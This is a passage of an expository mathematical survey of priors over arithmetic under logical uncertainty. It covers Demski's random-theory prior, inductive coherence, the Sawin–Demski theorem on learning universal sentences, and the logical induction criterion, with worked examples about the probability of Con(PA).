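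The answer changes if the language has more names. Hutter and colleagues discuss a description operator, which turns a property into a name for the one thing that has it. Suppose a predicate B holds of everything in a model except one nonstandard number. With the operator, "the number that is not B" names that exception. The Gaifman condition must then cover the new name, and a reasoner who confirms B(0), B(1), B(2), ... may never come to believe "for all n, B(n)". Hutter and colleagues leave the operator out of their logic and write that they know no other way to avoid the problem.

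Con(PA) has the same problem. Hutter and colleagues prove that any set of sentences with a model also has a separating model in some larger language. PA together with "PA is inconsistent" has a model, so it has a separating model once the language has enough extra names, and that model contains a named "proof" of a contradiction. Under the Cournot requirement, "PA is inconsistent" must then get positive probability, and the Gaifman condition no longer rules this out.

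With the extra names, Con(PA) is no longer certain, and its probability depends on the order of the list. If "PA is inconsistent" comes first and Con(PA) second, they are guaranteed probabilities of at least 1/2 and 1/6. The remaining 1/3 goes to models that we pick for other sentences. Con(PA) may be true or false in many of those, so its probability is between 1/6 and 1/2. If the first two entries are swapped, its probability is between 1/2 and 5/6.

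### Demski's random theories

*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski 2012) starts from algorithmic probability, a theory that goes back to Ray Solomonoff. The theory defines the probability of an output as the chance that a universal computer, which can run any program, produces it when fed random bits. Outputs that a short program can produce are the most likely. If one numbered the sentences of logic and read the nth bit of output as the truth value of the nth sentence, the output could break the rules of logic, so a reasoner who had accepted a sentence could still give positive probability to sentences that contradict it.

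Demski put the logic into the random process instead.

1. Start with an empty list of sentences.
2. Draw a sentence at random from a fixed distribution in which shorter sentences are generally likelier. Demski uses a simple random grammar that picks one piece of syntax at a time. To write the number in a symbol such as v₁₂, for example, it picks each digit with probability 1/11 and stops with probability 1/11.
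3. If the sentence contradicts the sentences kept so far, discard it. Otherwise add it to the list.
4. Go back to step 2, for ever.

Demski's prior draws sentences at random and adds each one to a list unless it contradicts those already there. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it appears on the list. Demski begins without axioms, but we can ask about Con(PA) by starting the list with the axioms of PA.

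The resulting probabilities are coherent. A theorem never contradicts anything consistent with the axioms, so with probability 1 the process will eventually draw and keep it. For any other sentence, the process eventually keeps either the sentence or its negation, and never both. The list therefore grows into a completion, and the probabilities come from a measure over completions. They are also non-dogmatic, because any sentence consistent with the base theory may be the first one drawn, so its probability is at least the chance of drawing it first.

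### A toy run

Let the base theory be PA, let B be Con(PA) and let A be Con(PA + Con(PA)). Suppose the language contains only A, B and their negations. PA proves that A implies B. Suppose also that A is one symbol longer than B, that a negation sign adds one symbol, and that each extra symbol halves a sentence's chance of being drawn. We can then draw from an urn of nine tickets, with four for B, two for "not B", two for A and one for "not A", and return each ticket after drawing it.

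One run might go like this. The first ticket is "not A", and the process keeps it. The second is A, which contradicts the first, so the process discards it. The third is B, which is consistent with "not A", so the process keeps it. Nothing new can enter the list after that, and the run has produced the completion in which PA is consistent but PA + Con(PA) is not. (With only four sentences, "completion" here means a verdict on each of them.)

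To find the probabilities, we look at the first ticket.

- B comes first with probability 4/9. A and "not A" are both still possible, and the process reaches A first with probability 2/3.
- "Not B" comes first with probability 2/9. This rules out A, so the process ends with "not A".
- A comes first with probability 2/9. This rules out "not B", so the process ends with B.
- "Not A" comes first with probability 1/9. B and "not B" are both still possible, and the process reaches B first with probability 2/3.

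So P(B) is 4/9 + 2/9 + (1/9 × 2/3) = 20/27, or about 0.74, and P(A) is (4/9 × 2/3) + 2/9 = 14/27, or about 0.52. P(A) is smaller, as coherence requires.

Now suppose the language has short forms for "PA is inconsistent" and "PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent", and expresses consistency by negating them. The mathematics is the same, but the consistency and inconsistency statements swap their chances of being drawn. If a negation sign adds nothing to the length, each sentence is exactly as likely as its negation.

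| Notation | Tickets for B, not B, A, not A | P(A) | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency has the short form | 4, 2, 2, 1 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Inconsistency has the short form | 2, 4, 1, 2 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Negation adds no length | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

Changing the notation lowers the probability of Con(PA) from 0.74 to 0.41, although neither notation contains information about whether PA is consistent. In the last row, Con(PA) stays above 1/2 because the process also reaches B whenever it draws A first.

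In the full language, infinitely many sentences bear on Con(PA), and one or more of them may settle it before the process draws Con(PA) itself. Every consistent sentence is guaranteed a probability at least as high as its chance of being drawn, but this bound is very weak. If the chance halves with each symbol, a sentence of forty symbols is guaranteed a probability of only about one in a trillion, and Con(PA) is much longer than that in the basic symbols of arithmetic. The guarantee therefore rules out only probabilities for Con(PA) that are extremely close to 0 or 1.

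### Approximating the process, and why it favours simple theories

No program can carry out step 3 exactly, because no program can always recognise that a set of sentences is consistent. Demski's approximation replaces the consistency test with a limited search. To estimate the probability of a sentence A, a program repeats the following loop, starting with a search limit of one.

1. Begin with an empty list and draw random sentences.
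2. After each draw, search for a contradiction for as long as the current limit allows. If the search finds one, remove the latest sentence.
3. Stop when the list contains A or "not A", and record which one it was.
4. Raise the limit and start again.

The estimate is the share of loops that ended with A. In the toy language with the first notation, early searches are too short to find the proof that A implies B, so the program sometimes keeps "not B" and A together. About two thirds of the early loops end with A, since A has two tickets and "not A" has one. Once searches are long enough to find the proof, the share is about 14/27, or 52 per cent. These later loops eventually outnumber the early ones, so the estimate falls towards 14/27. Demski proves that the estimates converge in general, so his prior is limit-computable.

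Demski's process gives a theory with a few short axioms a higher probability than one with many long axioms, because short sentences are more likely to be drawn early, and sentences kept early exclude later ones that contradict them. If infinitely many tosses are modelled as independent fair coins, "every toss lands heads" has probability 0. Demski's process can give this universal sentence positive probability because it can draw the sentence in a single step, and all its instances then follow.

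Demski hoped this would help formalise how mathematicians form conjectures. If a universal sentence has a proof too long for the program to find in the time available, the program treats the sentence like any other unsettled one, and the sentence's estimated probability should tend to rise as the program finds more true instances. Demski adds that making this precise requires further assumptions about the approximation.

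But the probability of a universal sentence need not approach 1 as its instances accumulate, which Demski acknowledges as a defect. The process may draw "for some n, not ψ(n)" early and then keep ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and every other instance, because first-order logic allows an exception that no numeral names. The prior therefore violates the Gaifman condition, as every non-dogmatic prior over PA must. In the toy run, Con(PA) gets a probability of only 0.74 even though PA proves every instance of it.

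### When short sentences ignore the statistics

Another objection came out of a December 2013 workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, credits it to Paul Christiano. The participants wanted a prior to respect statistics. If a reasoner learns that 90 per cent of a long list of sentences are true, and knows nothing else relevant, it should give each sentence a probability of about 0.9.

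Demski's prior fails this test. Hahn's example has 10¹⁰⁰ unrelated sentences φ(1), φ(2) and so on, but the arithmetic is easier with a thousand. Suppose the reasoner accepts as an axiom that exactly 900 of them are true, and that a sentence and its negation are equally likely draws. The process in effect tosses a fair coin to settle each of the first sentences it meets. After about 200 of them it has declared about 100 false, which is all that the axiom allows, so it must declare the other 800 or so true. If the order of the sentences were random, each would have a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9, as it should. But the process tends to meet short sentences first. In Hahn's much longer list, a short sentence such as φ(1) is almost certain to come early, so it gets a probability of about 0.5, while the long sentences get almost 1. φ(c) also gets about 0.5 whenever c is a huge number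 with a short description.

The objection is relevant to Con(PA). One statistical reason to trust that PA is consistent is that most axiom systems mathematicians have long relied on have not led to contradictions. A reasoner with Demski's prior could accept this generalisation and still barely raise its confidence in the systems with the shortest descriptions. Hahn lists possible remedies, such as replacing "90 per cent of the φ(i)" with "a φ(i) drawn at random, with shorter ones likelier, is true with probability 90 per cent", but presents none as a finished proposal.

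### Inductive coherence

Demski's approximation has another weakness, which concerns theorems. It may give a theorem any probability at all until the program finds a proof or refutation. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, a paper from April of that year with Demski among its authors, ask for more. They consider programs that produce a round of estimates for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and sequences of sentences that another program can write down quickly, with the nth sentence ready in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An inductively coherent program meets three conditions:

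- its estimates for a contradiction approach 0;
- its estimates for the nth sentence of a quick sequence converge if each sentence in the sequence provably implies the next;
- if three quick sequences are such that, for each n, the base theory proves that exactly one of the three nth sentences is true, the sum of the three nth estimates approaches 1. (The theory need not prove which one.)

Most of the guarantees come from the last condition. For example, the estimates that a certain computation gives 0 on input n, that it gives 1, and that it does neither must eventually add up to about 1, even if running the computation would take far too long. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that the estimates for any quick sequence of theorems approach 1, even if the shortest proofs grow much faster than the sentences do, and that provably equivalent sentences get nearly equal estimates. Since a sequence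 may repeat a single sentence forever, the limits also form a coherent distribution. The guarantees are stated in terms of rounds, and a single round may take exponential time or longer.

They meet these conditions with a variant of Demski's process that draws random programs instead of random sentences. Each program prints a possibly infinite list of sentences, and the process adds the whole list to the base theory if it is consistent with what is already there. One short program can print infinitely many theorems that follow a pattern, so the process is likely to pick up the whole pattern early, before the individual theorems are proved. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of blog posts, describes the same variant and notes that the process can start from no axioms or from any chosen set.

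A sensible reasoner would assign probability 1/10 to the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π being a 7, but Garrabrant and colleagues, who give this example, have no reason to expect an inductively coherent program to do so. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) handles patterns of this kind with a different method, which *Inductive Coherence* does not reconcile with its own. Another blog post, *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior*, argues that the program version also lacks the good properties of Solomonoff's method on empirical questions, though it calls its argument a proof sketch with a hole at the end.

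The choice of universal computer affects the probability of Con(PA), much as notation affected the probabilities in the toy run. Any universal computer can be modified to print Con(PA) and nothing else unless its input begins with ten ones, in which case it passes the rest of the input to the original computer. The modified computer is still universal, but the first program drawn prints Con(PA) with probability 1023/1024, so Con(PA) gets more than 0.999. If the modified computer prints "PA is inconsistent" instead, Con(PA) gets less than 0.001. In predicting a sequence of bits, such a bias would do little harm in the long run because new data would outweigh it. Here, the theorems of PA cannot outweigh it because the distribution already gives them probability 1.

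The definition of inductive coherence is even more permissive than the process. It depends only on what the base theory proves, so a program that works from a consistent theory stronger than PA also satisfies the definition for PA. One can run the process of Garrabrant and colleagues from PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", a theory that is consistent by Gödel's theorem. The estimates then satisfy all three conditions for PA, and the estimate for Con(PA) goes to 0.

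## The 2013 theorem on learning universal sentences

Gaifman's condition would exclude a prior that gives Con(PA) a probability near 0, but by Tarski's theorem no program can satisfy the full condition. A natural compromise is to require it only for Π1 sentences, where evidence is easiest to collect. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, every even number checked will satisfy it, and it seems reasonable that a reasoner who keeps checking should approach certainty. This requirement, that belief in a true Π1 sentence approach 1 as the reasoner confirms its instances, is called Gaifman inductivity.

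At a July 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Will Sawin, then at Princeton, and Demski showed that learning true Π1 sentences in this way has a drawback. According to MIRI's *New report*, the post that announced their December 2014 paper, an agent that does so and has "some plausible coherence properties" must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π2 sentences.

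### Two assumptions and a self-referential sentence

The theorem concerns a program that, at each stage m = 1, 2, 3, …, prints a fraction Pₘ(φ) between 0 and 1 for each sentence φ. With PA as the base theory, the theorem follows from two assumptions.

- *Learning.* If φ is a true Π1 sentence, Pₘ(φ) approaches 1 as m grows.
- *Weak coherence.* If PA proves that two sentences are not both true, and the probability of one approaches 1, then the probability of the other approaches 0.

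It follows that for every ε > 0 there is a true Π2 sentence χ whose probability is below ε at infinitely many stages. If the probabilities of χ converge, their limit is at most ε. The theorem does not assume that the probabilities converge, or that they add up properly at any stage.

The proof uses the coding technique behind Tarski's theorem. Let ε be 0.01.

1. Construct a sentence χ that PA proves equivalent to "for every n there is a stage m after n at which the program's probability for χ is below 0.01". To check a single stage, one runs the program and compares two fractions, so χ is a Π2 sentence.
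2. Suppose χ is false. Then after some stage, say stage 5,000, the probability of χ never falls below 0.01. Let σ be the sentence "at every stage after 5,000, the probability of χ is at least 0.01". This is a true Π1 sentence.
3. PA proves that σ and χ are not both true, because χ implies that the probability does fall below 0.01 at some stage after 5,000.
4. By the learning assumption, the probability of σ approaches 1. By weak coherence, the probability of χ approaches 0, so it falls below 0.01 at some stage after 5,000. This contradicts σ.
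5. So χ is true, and its probability is below 0.01 at infinitely many stages.

Suppose the program starts with a probability of 0.5 for χ. While that probability stays above 0.01, the sentence "the probability of χ never falls below 0.01" passes one check after another, and the program's confidence in it grows. Once this confidence reaches 0.995, a coherent program can give χ at most 0.005. If that happens at stage 800, the sentence the program had come to believe is now false. The program may then raise χ to 0.3 again, but "the probability of χ never falls below 0.01 after stage 800" starts to pass checks, and the program's growing confidence in it eventually forces the probability of χ down. That probability can keep rising and falling in this way or stay below 0.01 for good, and χ is true in both cases.

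A small change to the sentence brings the limit, if there is one, down to exactly 0. Let χ say that for every k and every n, its own probability is below 1/k at some stage after n. The two opening universal quantifiers count as one, so χ is still a Π2 sentence, and the same proof shows that it is true. χ is also short, since apart from the program's code it needs only a fixed amount of text.

Each instance of χ, such as "there is a stage after 5,000 at which the probability is below 0.01", is a true Σ1 sentence, and PA proves it. A coherent program therefore becomes certain of every instance, yet its probability for χ itself, which says that all of them hold, keeps returning to below 0.01. The suspicious reasoner of the first section treated Con(PA) in the same way. Learning Π1 sentences from their instances thus prevents the program from learning Π2 sentences in the same way.

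Finding the proof above need not raise the program's probability for χ, because the proof assumes that the program satisfies learning and weak coherence. PA can carry out the argument, but this only proves "if this program satisfies both assumptions, then χ". A coherent program cannot give the "if" part a higher probability than χ. A program that learns every true Π1 sentence must therefore be nearly certain, again and again, that it fails one of the two assumptions.

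### What this adds to Tarski's theorem

The argument from Tarski's theorem in the second section, which shows that no program can be right about all of arithmetic, uses Gaifman's condition at every level of quantifiers. Sawin and Demski's result uses only the first level, so it also rules out a program that learns Π1 sentences and keeps an open mind about the rest.

The 2013 theorem is about programs, whereas Tarski's argument covers every definable distribution. If the program could consult a list of which programs halt, it could settle every Π1 sentence. The comparison in step 1 would then be harder to express, so χ would be a Π3 sentence (one more alternation of quantifiers than Π2), and a program with this list that learned every true Π2 sentence would have to disbelieve some true Π3 sentence.

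Hutter and colleagues end their paper by briefly discussing how reasoning agents might use and approximate their theory. No program can converge to their prior on every sentence of arithmetic, but a designer might settle for one that can confirm Π1 universal sentences from examples, as the prior does. Such a program would still be badly wrong about other sentences. Over PA with the ordinary numerals, the prior gives χ probability 1, but the program gives it less than 0.01 at infinitely many stages.

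### Whether Gaifman and Snir had already proved it

Gaifman and Snir proved in 1982 that some Π2 sentence gets probability 0 from every definable prior. People who discussed the 2013 result have asked whether it is a special case of this theorem, and it does not appear to be.

Their sentence concerns an empirical predicate, such as "toss n lands heads". It states that toss n lands heads exactly when n is the code number of a true sentence of arithmetic. It does this by listing the rules that truth obeys, such as that the negation of a sentence gets heads exactly when the sentence gets tails, and that a "for all" sentence gets heads exactly when all its instances do. If a definable prior gave this description of the tosses a positive probability, an arithmetical sentence would be true exactly when the prior gave positive probability to "the description holds, and the toss with this sentence's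 code number lands heads". A formula would then define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem shows is impossible.

That sentence is consistent, meaning it holds in some possible world, but it may be false in ours, and a person who gives it probability 0 will probably never regret it. Sawin and Demski's χ, by contrast, is true. It is also purely arithmetical, and Gaifman and Snir's priors are certain of every arithmetical truth, so none of them comes from the kind of program the 2013 theorem covers. A single sentence about the tosses defeats every definable prior, whereas χ is constructed for one particular program.

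Another theorem in the same paper uses a more similar method. Gaifman and Snir credit Putnam with the idea of using a diagonal argument here, which builds a hypothesis from the probabilities it is meant to defeat. Given any definable prior, they construct a rule under which each toss goes roughly the way to which the prior gives the lower probability. However many tosses have followed the rule, the prior gives the next one a probability of at most, say, 0.51 of following it. The prior therefore gives probability 0 to "Every toss follows the rule", which is a Π1 sentence about the tosses if the prior is computable.

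Limit-computable priors do better on sentences about tosses. Gaifman and Snir construct one that gives positive probability to every Π1 sentence about the tosses that holds in some world. Under Gaifman's condition, a reasoner can then learn any of these sentences from its instances. But their reasoner starts with all the arithmetical truths. Without them, a limit-computable prior cannot learn even the true Π1 sentences of arithmetic.

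### When probabilities converge to coherent limits

Sawin and Demski's theorem does not rule out a program that learns every true Π1 sentence but disbelieves some Π2 sentences. No such program can have probabilities that converge to coherent limits. This follows from another self-referential sentence, ψ.

Call a stage low if the probability of ψ is below 1/2 at every later stage, and high if that probability is above 1/4 at every later stage. Let ψ say that some low stage has no high stage at or before it. Since the probabilities of ψ converge, some stage is low or high.

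- *A low stage k comes first.* Then "k is low" is a true Π1 sentence, and its probability approaches 1. Finite calculations show that no stage up to k is high, so PA proves that if k is low, ψ is true. By coherence ψ has limit 1. But k is low, so the limit is at most 1/2.
- *A high stage k comes first, or at the same time as the first low one.* Then "k is high" is a true Π1 sentence with limit 1. Finite calculations show that no stage before k is low, so PA proves that if k is high, ψ is false. By coherence ψ has limit 0. But k is high, so the limit is at least 1/4.

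Both cases are impossible, so some true Π1 sentence has a limit below 1. The same argument shows that some true Π1 sentence has a limit below 0.9. If every true Π1 sentence had a limit of at least 0.9, the limit of ψ would be at least 0.9 in the first case and at most 0.1 in the second, and both cases would still lead to contradictions.

Conditioning lowers the bound to 0. Let q be the infimum of the limits of true Π1 sentences, and suppose q is positive. Choose a true Π1 sentence τ with a limit below q/0.9, and condition on it. For any true Π1 sentence ρ, "ρ and τ" is equivalent to a true Π1 sentence, so its limit is at least q, and the probability of ρ given τ is more than 0.9. But the conditioned distribution is still coherent and limit-computable, so by the earlier bound some true Π1 sentence has a probability below 0.9 in it. This is a contradiction, so q is 0.

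Every coherent, limit-computable prior over PA therefore gives arbitrarily low probabilities to some true Π1 sentences. This applies to Demski's prior and to the mixtures of Mercier and colleagues, even if the mixtures' list of sentences begins with Con(PA). It also means that no coherent, limit-computable rule can extend the opinions of the first section's trusting reasoner to all sentences and give every true Π1 sentence a probability of at least 0.01.

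A comment under *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* applied Sawin and Demski's theorem to uniform coherence, an early form of inductive coherence. The commenter argued that uniform coherence leads to certainty about every true Π1 sentence, and so to disbelief in other true sentences, which "likely means it's not quite what we want". The premise is mistaken, because the limits of a uniformly coherent program form a coherent, limit-computable prior, and no such prior learns every true Π1 sentence. The conclusion still holds, because the prior gives low probabilities to some true Π1 sentences.

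### The choice that remains

Some programs satisfy Sawin and Demski's two assumptions. At stage m, such a program can go through the first m Π1 sentences in order and keep each one unless it has found a counterexample below m, or a proof of at most m symbols that the sentence contradicts PA and the sentences already kept. It then goes through the first m sentences of other kinds and keeps those for which it finds no such contradiction. Kept sentences get probability 1 and all others get 0. The program drops each false Π1 sentence once it reaches the first counterexample. From some stage on, the sentences kept before any given true Π1 sentence are therefore all true, so the program keeps that sentence too. It thus learns every true Π1 sentence, but by the argument about ψ, its probabilities cannot also converge to coherent limits.

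A designer therefore has to choose between doubting some true Π1 sentences and using probabilities that either never converge or converge to something incoherent. One argument for learning the Π1 sentences is that a reasoner who believes a false one will eventually find a counterexample. Π2 sentences lack this safeguard, but some matter in practice. For example, "this program halts on every input" is a Π2 sentence, and programmers have reason to care whether it is true.

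If the prior is non-dogmatic, doubting true Π1 sentences seems less harmful than letting the probability of a sentence like χ converge to 0. A reasoner who later accepts a doubted Π1 sentence as an axiom can still condition on it, but conditioning cannot raise a probability of 0. The limit beliefs of Garrabrant and colleagues' logical inductor are coherent and limit-computable, so they assign probability below 1 to some true Π1 sentences.

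## The logical induction criterion of 2016 and what it settles

Every coherent, limit-computable prior doubts some true Π1 sentences, so a good prior cannot be required to be certain of all the true ones. Garrabrant and colleagues instead require that no efficient trader can exploit a reasoner's prices by betting against it. All their theorems about the limit beliefs, including the doubt about Con(PA), follow from this requirement.

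### Prices, worlds and traders

A *deductive process* is a program that supplies new theorems by printing a finite set of sentences each day, and it never withdraws one. For example, on day n it might print the theorems of PA that have proofs of at most n characters. A *market* is a program that sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence on each day. A share in a sentence is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

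On day n, nobody knows which of the unproved sentences are true, so the definition values shares in *worlds*. A world labels every sentence true or false, consistently with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". It survives day n if it labels true everything the deductive process has printed so far. A quantified sentence counts as a single unit, so on day 1 a world may label "every number is even" true and "3 is even" false. That world is eliminated only when the deductive process has printed theorems that connect the two sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that, if we numbered the quantified sentences, the market would only ever receive information such as "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true". The worlds that survive every day are exactly the completions of PA.

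A *trader* is a program that outputs a trading strategy for each day n, in time polynomial in n. The strategy specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to and including that day. For example, if φ is priced at 0.50 and "not not φ" at 0.53, a trader might buy 0.03 shares of φ and sell 0.03 shares of "not not φ". It can do this without estimating whether φ is true.

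The number of shares a trader buys or sells must vary continuously with the prices. Gödel's coding technique lets us write a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. Without the continuity rule, a trader could buy this sentence at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more, and so would trade at every price. Under the rule, a trader who buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do nothing at some price in between.

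The same sentence shows why traders have a time limit. A trader with enough time to run the market's own program could work out the price on day n before trading, and from that whether the sentence was true. It could profit repeatedly from new sentences of this kind, so no computable market could withstand all such traders.

In each world that survives day n, a trader's net worth is its cash plus the value of its shares in that world. The trader *exploits* the market if these net worths, over all days and all surviving worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

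Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process prints the sentence on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, and in some surviving worlds its shares are worthless. From day 10 on, each share is worth a dollar in every surviving world, so the trader's net worth grows by 50 cents a day without limit, though it has never risked more than $4.50.

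A trader can also profit from sentences that PA will never decide, without knowing which of them are true. If Con(PA) costs 20 cents and "PA is inconsistent" costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every world, so the shares are worth $10. A market that kept these prices would lose without limit.

A market is a *logical inductor* over PA if no efficient trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor.

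### The prices converge to a coherent distribution

The price of every sentence converges. Suppose instead that the price of φ fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy φ below 45 cents, sell it above 55, and make at least 10 cents on every full swing. In the actual proof, the trader must also phase its orders in and out to satisfy the continuity rule, and it must limit its holdings. A trader who bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 might profit each time, but its possible losses would grow without limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market. The trader in the proof never owns more than one share of φ, so it never risks more than 50 cents.

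The limit prices form a coherent distribution. Suppose PA refutes "φ and ψ", and the limit prices are 0.30 for φ, 0.40 for ψ and 0.60 for "φ or ψ". Coherence requires 0.70 for "φ or ψ". A trader waits until the prices have nearly settled and the deductive process has ruled out "φ and ψ". It then buys "φ or ψ" and sells φ and ψ every day. The payoffs cancel out in every surviving world, and the trader keeps about 10 cents a day. Similar traders buy any theorem whose limit price is below 1 and sell any refutable sentence whose limit price is above 0.

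The criterion does not restrict prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor remains one even if all its prices on day 23 are set to 0. Changing prices on finitely many days alters a trader's net worth by a bounded amount, which never determines whether the trader exploits the market. It also leaves the limiting prices unchanged. The freedom that concerns Con(PA) is different because it remains after infinitely many days of trading.

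### Doubt about every undecided sentence

If PA does not refute φ, the limit belief P∞(φ) is above 0, and if PA does not prove φ, it is below 1. To prove the first half, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader with one dollar. It buys a share of φ for at most 50 cents when the price falls below 1/2, another for at most 25 cents when the price falls below 1/4, and so on. If the price went to 0, the trader would keep accumulating shares without limit while spending at most a dollar in total. Because PA does not refute φ, on every day φ is true in some surviving world, where each share is worth a dollar. The trader's possible net worth would therefore grow without limit, so it would exploit the market. The proof of the second half uses a trader that sells φ as its price approaches 1.

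A logical inductor over PA violates the Gaifman condition on Con(PA). Every instance of Con(PA) is a theorem of PA and has limit price 1, but Con(PA) itself is not a theorem of PA, so its limit price is below 1.

Suppose the price of Con(PA) approached 1. The trader in this proof would then collect cheap shares in "PA is inconsistent", which have value only in worlds like the model M of the first section, where some nonstandard number codes a "proof" of a contradiction. If PA is consistent, the trader will never be paid. The market would still count as exploited, even though it was right about the ordinary numbers, because the definition of exploitation includes gains in any surviving world and no theorem of PA rules out worlds like M.

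Suppose we changed the definition so that a trader exploits the market only if its *guaranteed* net worth, the lowest figure among all surviving worlds, rises without limit. The convergence and coherence theorems would still hold, because the traders that force them profit in every surviving world, but non-dogmatism would fail. A logical inductor over the stronger theory PA + Con(PA) gives Con(PA) a limit of 1, and it would pass the weaker test for PA, because a trader with unlimited guaranteed gains in all the worlds that survive PA's theorems would also have them in the smaller set that survives the theorems of PA + Con(PA). An inductor over PA + "PA is inconsistent" would pass for the same reason, and it gives Con(PA) a limit of 0. The original definition excludes both extremes as going beyond what proof supports.

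The inductor's doubt about Con(PA) therefore comes from non-dogmatism. Computability and a coherent limit don't require this doubt, since the inductor over PA + Con(PA) has both and its probability for Con(PA) converges to 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues defend non-dogmatism on the grounds that it lets a reasoner condition on undecidable sentences later. They define the conditional price of φ given ψ as the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at 1 because early prices can be badly incoherent. For example, if "φ and ψ" is priced at 12 cents on day 17 and ψ at 1 cent, the uncapped ratio is 12. They prove that conditioning an inductor over PA on any sentence ψ consistent with PA gives a logical inductor over PA + ψ. Anyone who accepts Con(PA) can therefore condition on it and have an inductor that is certain of it, though this inductor still leaves Con(PA + Con(PA)) open.

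Non-dogmatism also implies that there is no general way to compute how long the prices take to settle. Suppose a program could compute, for each theorem and each margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of 1. We could then test whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once. One looks for a proof, and the other looks for a margin and a later day than the program computes for it, on which the sentence's price is outside that margin. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second cannot. If it isn't, its limit price is below 1 by non-dogmatism, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA, so no program can compute those days.

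### Floors under the probabilities

Non-dogmatism gives each sentence's probability its own lower bound above 0, but across infinitely many sentences these bounds could shrink towards 0. This matters for theories with infinitely many axioms, such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. If a reasoner started from pure logic and gave each axiom of ZFC an independent probability of 1/2, the probability of all of them together would be 0, and no evidence could raise it.

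Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can list a sequence of sentences that are jointly consistent with the base theory, an inductor's limit beliefs in those sentences are all at least some fixed ε > 0. They call this *uniform non-dogmatism* and credit its first formal statement to Demski's 2012 paper. Applied to the conjunctions of the first n axioms of ZFC, it implies that an inductor gives the whole theory a positive probability, provided ZFC is consistent.

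The proof uses a trader T(k) for each k. T(k) goes through the list and buys shares whenever the price is below 1/(k + 1), up to k + 1 shares in total, so it spends at most a dollar. If there were no ε, each T(k) would eventually buy all its shares, and in a world where every sentence on the list is true, it would gain at least k dollars. No single T(k) exploits the market, because its gains are limited. But a trader that combines half of T(2), a quarter of T(8), an eighth of T(24) and so on, with general term 1/2ʲ of T(j × 2ʲ), does exploit it. This trader risks at most a dollar in total, while its parts can gain 1, 2, 3 and more dollars, so its possible gains have no limit.

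A similar proof yields the *Occam bounds*, which depend on how complex a sentence is. The prefix complexity κ(φ) is the length in bits of the shortest input that makes a fixed universal computer print φ. For every logical inductor there is a positive constant C such that any sentence φ that is independent of the base theory satisfies

C × 2^(−κ(φ)) ≤ P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)).

The traders in this proof spend at most 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars on each sentence φ. These amounts add up to no more than a dollar, which is why the floor is proportional to 2^(−κ(φ)).

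For any one sentence, the Occam bounds add nothing to non-dogmatism, because a small enough C fits any probability strictly between 0 and 1, and the theorem doesn't give the value of C. If C were 2⁻²⁰, the probability of a sentence of complexity 30 would only have to lie between 2⁻⁵⁰ (about one in a quadrillion) and 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰, so both 0.99 and 0.02 would be allowed. The bounds restrict only how fast probabilities may shrink along an infinite family of sentences. The choice of universal computer doesn't matter to the theorem, since changing the computer only changes C.

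Garrabrant and colleagues also compare the limit beliefs with Solomonoff's algorithmic probability, from which Demski started. They add new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to the language, each true or false, with no axioms about them. These symbols could record the results of an experiment. The *universal semimeasure* of a finite string of 0s and 1s is the probability that a random program's output begins with it. They prove that P∞ gives every string at least some fixed positive fraction of its probability under the universal semimeasure.

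Suppose every b is true, so that the string is all 1s, and suppose a ten-bit program prints 1s forever. The universal semimeasure gives every string of 1s at least 1/1024, so P∞ gives "the first n are all true" at least some fixed positive probability, however large n is. Since these probabilities fall towards a positive limit, the ratio of each to the one before approaches 1. A reasoner who conditions P∞ on a long enough run of 1s is therefore nearly certain that the next bit is 1.

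By uniform non-dogmatism, P∞ gives positive total probability to the bit strings that encode a completion of PA, while the universal semimeasure gives them 0. The reason is that no program can correctly sort all the programs that print 0 and halt from all those that print 1 and halt. If the universal semimeasure gave the completions of PA positive weight, a program could do this sorting by going through the sentences one by one and following the majority of that weight on each.

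New data eventually outweigh the unspecified fraction for the b symbols, just as they outweigh the choice of universal computer in the program version of Demski's process. But no theorem of PA can outweigh the choice of a probability for Con(PA).

### Bounded consistency

An inductor becomes confident that nobody will find a contradiction in PA. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction from PA has f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n grows.

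The sentence for day n is quick to write because it can refer to f(n) by the program that computes it. Each of these sentences is a theorem of PA, but its shortest proof may be far too long for the deductive process to find by day n. Suppose the nth sentence were priced at 90 cents or less on day n for infinitely many n. A trader could buy a share on such a day, wait until the deductive process had proved the sentence, take a profit of at least 10 cents, and start again. Its profits would grow without limit while it never had more than a dollar at risk, which the criterion rules out. The market must therefore learn to price these theorems near a dollar by day n, even when their proofs come much later.

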